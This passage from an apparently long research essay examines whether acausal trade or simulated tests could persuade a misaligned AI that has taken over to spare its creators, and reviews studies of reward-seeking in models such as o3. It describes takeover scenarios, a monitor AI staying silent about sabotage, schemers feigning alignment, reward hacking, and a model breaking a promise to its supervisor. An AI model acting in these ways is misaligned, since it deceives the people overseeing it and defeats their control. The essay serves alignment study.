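This makes the rule much harder to establish. An AI that joins keeps its trade with members, worth *w* × *T*, but gives up its trade with everyone else, worth (1 − *w*) × *T*. It loses comparatively little by sparing its makers, so it gains from joining only if *w* is above about one half. Without the requirement to shun outsiders, one part in 500 million was enough to make up for a year's delay. Refusing only a small fraction of deals doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces what an AI gains by joining and what it gives up in the same proportion.

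If misaligned AIs control 90% of worlds and a similar share of trade, members can't hold a majority of trade unless many of those AIs join. Each AI then has a reason to do what most of the others do, whether that is joining or staying out. If most stay out, only agents who act out of conviction, whatever they lose by it, will still refuse to deal with an AI that killed its makers.

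## What the AI would have to want, and what present models show

An offer of planets or continued trade works only on an AI that wants what is offered. Most examples so far have used a paperclip maximizer, which values planets equally in every world. That simplifies the arithmetic, but an AI that takes over might want something quite different.

To compare goals, suppose that alignment succeeds in half of all worlds and that predictions in the worlds that give the reward are always correct. Then *m* and *s* both equal 1, and the AI spares its creators if it values the reward more than what it gives up.

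### AIs that always want more

A paperclip maximizer that gives up one planet and gets ten in return gains nine planets, and so does any other AI that wants as much as possible of something harmless. Matolcsi's example in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is an AI that wants to fill space with rats on heroin.

An AI might also care about other worlds, but less than about its own. Let *d* be the value it places on a planet in another world, where a planet in its own world counts as 1. It then spares its creators if *d* × *R* > *c*.

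| Value of a planet elsewhere (*d*) | Reward needed for one planet | Share of its universe each paying world must give for a year's delay, no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 1,000 planets | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in a million | Over a million planets | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Over a billion planets | 1 in 5 |
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

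A rich civilization could therefore offer enough to persuade an AI that cared a million times less about other worlds than about its own. But if the AI doesn't care about other worlds at all, no reward is large enough. If most AIs are like this by default, as Finnveden suspects, trade fails with most of them.

A simulated test could still influence such an AI, because the simulators are in the same universe as the AI they are testing and can reward it there.

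### AIs that can have enough

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explains why a paperclip maximizer has little to lose by rebelling. If it started making paperclips under human control, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down, so it can make many only by escaping. Forethought recommends that AI companies consider making their AIs risk-averse. A risk-averse AI prefers a modest but certain gain to a gamble for everything, because each extra planet matters less to it than the last.

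Some AIs of this kind would also accept much smaller rewards from other worlds. Suppose an AI scores each world by the square root of the number of planets it controls there, then adds up the scores. Taking over a universe of 2 × 10^21 planets gives it a score of about 45 billion. If it has no rivals, waiting a year means losing 400 billion planets but lowers its score by only about 4.5. Gaining 20 planets in a world where it has none would raise its score by about the same amount, so it would wait a year in exchange for 21. If alignment succeeded in only 10% of worlds, it would need about 1,620.

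Agents in the other world need to offer the AI so little because it owns nothing there, and it values the first few planets it gets in a world the most. This advantage would disappear if the AI valued its holdings by the square root of their total across all worlds, because an extra planet would then add equally little in any world.

Other AIs might want to finish a limited task, as the rogue AI in Nelson's plan wants to finish its calculation. Once such an AI has enough matter for the task, more matter is useful only for reducing the risk of failure, such as by rechecking its answer or guarding against interference, including from living people. Suppose sparing people lowers its chance of finishing by one in a million. If simulators would let it finish only if it spared people, it should spare them as long as it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above about one in a million.

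This AI has less to gain from trade without simulation. If it wants the answer worked out in its own world, it gains nothing when someone in another world does so. If it doesn't care which world the answer is found in, and there are very many worlds, some other AI has probably finished the task already.

### AIs that want survival or reward

An AI might care only about its own experience, such as staying switched on or keeping its reward signal high. Planets in other worlds would then be worthless to it, but simulators could give it what it wants by letting it run on a server.

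Suppose this AI, once in control, can keep its reward at the maximum whether or not people survive, except for a one-in-a-million risk that survivors would interfere. It should then spare them even if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is only slightly higher than one in a million.

But anyone else could influence an AI that wants only reward just as easily by simulating it. Such an AI has little use for the universe, so it might give the universe to strangers, whereas a paperclip maximizer wouldn't do that for a 2% chance of ten planets. The reward-seeking AI would kill people if it thought there was a 2% chance that its simulators wanted people dead and a 1% chance that they wanted people spared.

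To fix this, kind simulators would have to run more tests rather than offer more, because both sides already offer the maximum reward. Each copy needs only a server, not a share of a fixed number of planets, so whoever has the most computing power has an advantage.

### Aims that concern people

Matolcsi thinks it fairly likely that an AI would want something its simulators couldn't ethically provide. Developers train AIs on human writing, so an AI could end up with strong preferences about what happens to people or other sentient beings, and giving it ten planets to satisfy them might be an atrocity. Or it might want something from the people on Earth that would take away their freedom. It might also lose interest in the people in a test if it found out that they were actors or weren't conscious.

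For these cases Matolcsi proposes a substitute. Once the AI has changed its code so that it will leave people alone, the simulators reveal themselves and look for something morally acceptable that the AI values as much as getting its way on ten planets. Suppose the AI values getting its way with the people on Earth as much as 1,000 planets of the best substitute. Each world making the offer then has to give more than 1,000 planets, or more than 9,000 if alignment succeeds in only 10% of worlds. It could spare either number. If the AI accepts no substitute, no number of planets is enough, and Matolcsi expects that it might destroy the Earth anyway.

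An AI with cruel aims could fill its whole universe with suffering. Matolcsi would give such an AI a lot in exchange for a commitment not to do the worst of what it wanted. Total utilitarians see the ordinary trade as a loss, but they might support this larger one.

### Rewards from a distance

AIs that want reward are especially relevant because of how developers train present models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to seek the score.

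Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of "fitness-seeker", an AI that seeks reward or something closely tied to success in training. One kind wants high reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward with the present one. Another cares only about the return on its current action, the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting less. A third wants developers to keep using it and would give up reward for that.

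An AI that discounts later rewards may ignore anything promised for the far future. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one. Someone who simulated the moment of choice could avoid this problem by rewarding the AI immediately.

In February 2026 Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, published the post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Distant incentives are rewards promised for later or offered from outside the developer's control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published that May, argues that whoever ends up in power will probably use at least a few resources to reward AIs for what they did earlier, because so little is needed. The winners could do this directly or through simulation. An AI that foresaw this might try to please them without ever having heard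 from them.

The winner could be a misaligned AI that rewards other AIs for having helped it take over. Suppose developers use one AI to monitor another, and the monitor wants only reward. It normally has no reason to protect the other AI. But it might expect a misaligned AI to reward it for keeping quiet about sabotage if that AI wins, and humans to reward it for reporting the sabotage if they stay in control. If the rewards are equal and it thinks the misaligned AI has a 30% chance of winning and humans have a 70% chance of staying in control, it reports the sabotage. Once it thinks the misaligned AI is more likely to win, it keeps quiet, which makes a takeover even more likely.

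*Fitness-Seekers* speculates that some AIs might therefore act like schemers, which pretend to be aligned so that they can gain power later. It credits Carlsmith with a related idea, in which an AI with only short-term goals believes that a future AI is simulating it to reward it for helping with a takeover. Matolcsi's tests are meant to make an AI merciful after it has won, but tests like Carlsmith's could use the same disposition to help an AI win.

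Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog. The dog obeys its trainer as long as that seems the best way to get food, but becomes much less helpful if it finds a spilled stash. Distant rewards are like the stash. Mallen proposes giving such AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate, so that outsiders have less to tempt them with.

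Developers could also try to train AIs to respond only to the developers' incentives. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests training copies of an AI in situations that look identical but have rewards designed by different people, then deploying only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. If this worked perfectly, the AI would ignore distant rewards for sparing its makers as well as those for betraying them. Developers should probably accept that, because an AI that never takes over protects people better than one that takes over and has a reason to be merciful.

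People also disagree about whether rewards after the fact can motivate anyone. In one online discussion, a participant was confident that they could, even for a one-time act, but didn't know how to calculate the size of the effect. Another thought a correct calculation might show practically no effect on humans living before superintelligence. People have little historical reason to expect such rewards, since later societies have rarely given anyone material rewards for what they did long before.

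### Asking models about Newcomb's problem

One way to study how AIs might respond to acausal rewards is to ask them about decision theory. In November 2024 Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Decision theorists all agree on the answers to some of the questions, such as what a particular theory recommends, but disagree on others.

The models tested differed considerably in their attitudes, and each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across different kinds of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent can have reason to spare its creators, so this mildly supports the argument, although AI has advanced a great deal since those models.

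However, the models were only answering questions. A model that recommends taking one box gives up no money. Its answer could reflect the large amount of human writing it has read about the problem, or the helpful character its developers trained it to have, more than what it would do with a planet at stake. A person who defends one-boxing in a seminar might also take both boxes if the $1,000 were real.

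### Whether models follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested behaviour instead of stated views. They wanted to know whether a model's actions depend on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained the model on invented articles and textbooks that treated a claim about the grader as true, because a model given the claim in a prompt might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

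In one experiment, researchers made two copies of a model. One learned that graders reward a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies use the first style. They call the difference the grader gap, and it shows how far the model follows graders' preferences over users'.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, explains why one copy would not have been enough. A model that learned only that graders like a style might assume users like it too, or use it more because it had just read about it. The researchers also compared authorities other than the grader, including an invented European regulation.

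They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

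| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before the extra training, so the belief that graders reward honesty made it much more honest. Agents in other worlds would need this kind of effect, where a belief about who gives rewards makes a usually badly behaved model behave well. But that belief could also be reversed, as with the AI that obeys whichever simulators seem most likely.

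The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, meaning to get a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. This version's grader gap for one coding style averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, and Redwood had also judged that it had learned the habit less deeply.

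Only some reward-hacking models could respond to rewards from another world. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. An AI that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that avoids cheating on a programming test only because a grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking. Agents in another world could hope to influence the model taking the test but not the boat AI, which can't think about who is rewarding it.

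Visible rewards may influence an AI more than rewards it has to infer. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make an AI chase a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of its real task. The AI did this even in kinds of task it hadn't trained on. An AI in a lost world would see no such display and would have to work out that a reward existed.

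Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the effect found in o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The difference could come from the amount of training, the model's ability or something else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for finding out which training pressures make a trait more common, which is meant to help developers deal with the cause of a misaligned trait.

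None of these experiments tested a response to another world. A grader is part of the model's own training, and the grader's scores have repeatedly changed the model, which nobody in another world has ever done. The grader gap measures how much a model changes its behaviour for a reward it believes in, while sensitivity, *s*, measures how much the reward depends on what the AI would do. An AI could respond strongly to rewards and still have no reason to spare anyone if the distant agents couldn't predict it.

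Højmark and colleagues also didn't try to separate models that value reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other goal. The difference would be very important after a takeover. An AI that had pleased its graders only to avoid modification could stop once they had no power over it, and its other goal would decide whether any offer appealed to it. An AI that valued reward itself is harder to predict once nobody is grading it. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, it might act as though it were still in training, because its choice would affect its reward only if it were. It would then have to guess who was grading it and whether they wanted people to live.

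Researchers could test part of this with the same method. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which distant civilizations reward AIs for sparing their makers, train another on documents in which those civilizations reward the opposite, and compare how the copies behave in simulated takeovers. The result would show whether the model acts on such a belief after acquiring it. A superintelligence would have to reach the belief by its own reasoning, which the experiment wouldn't test.
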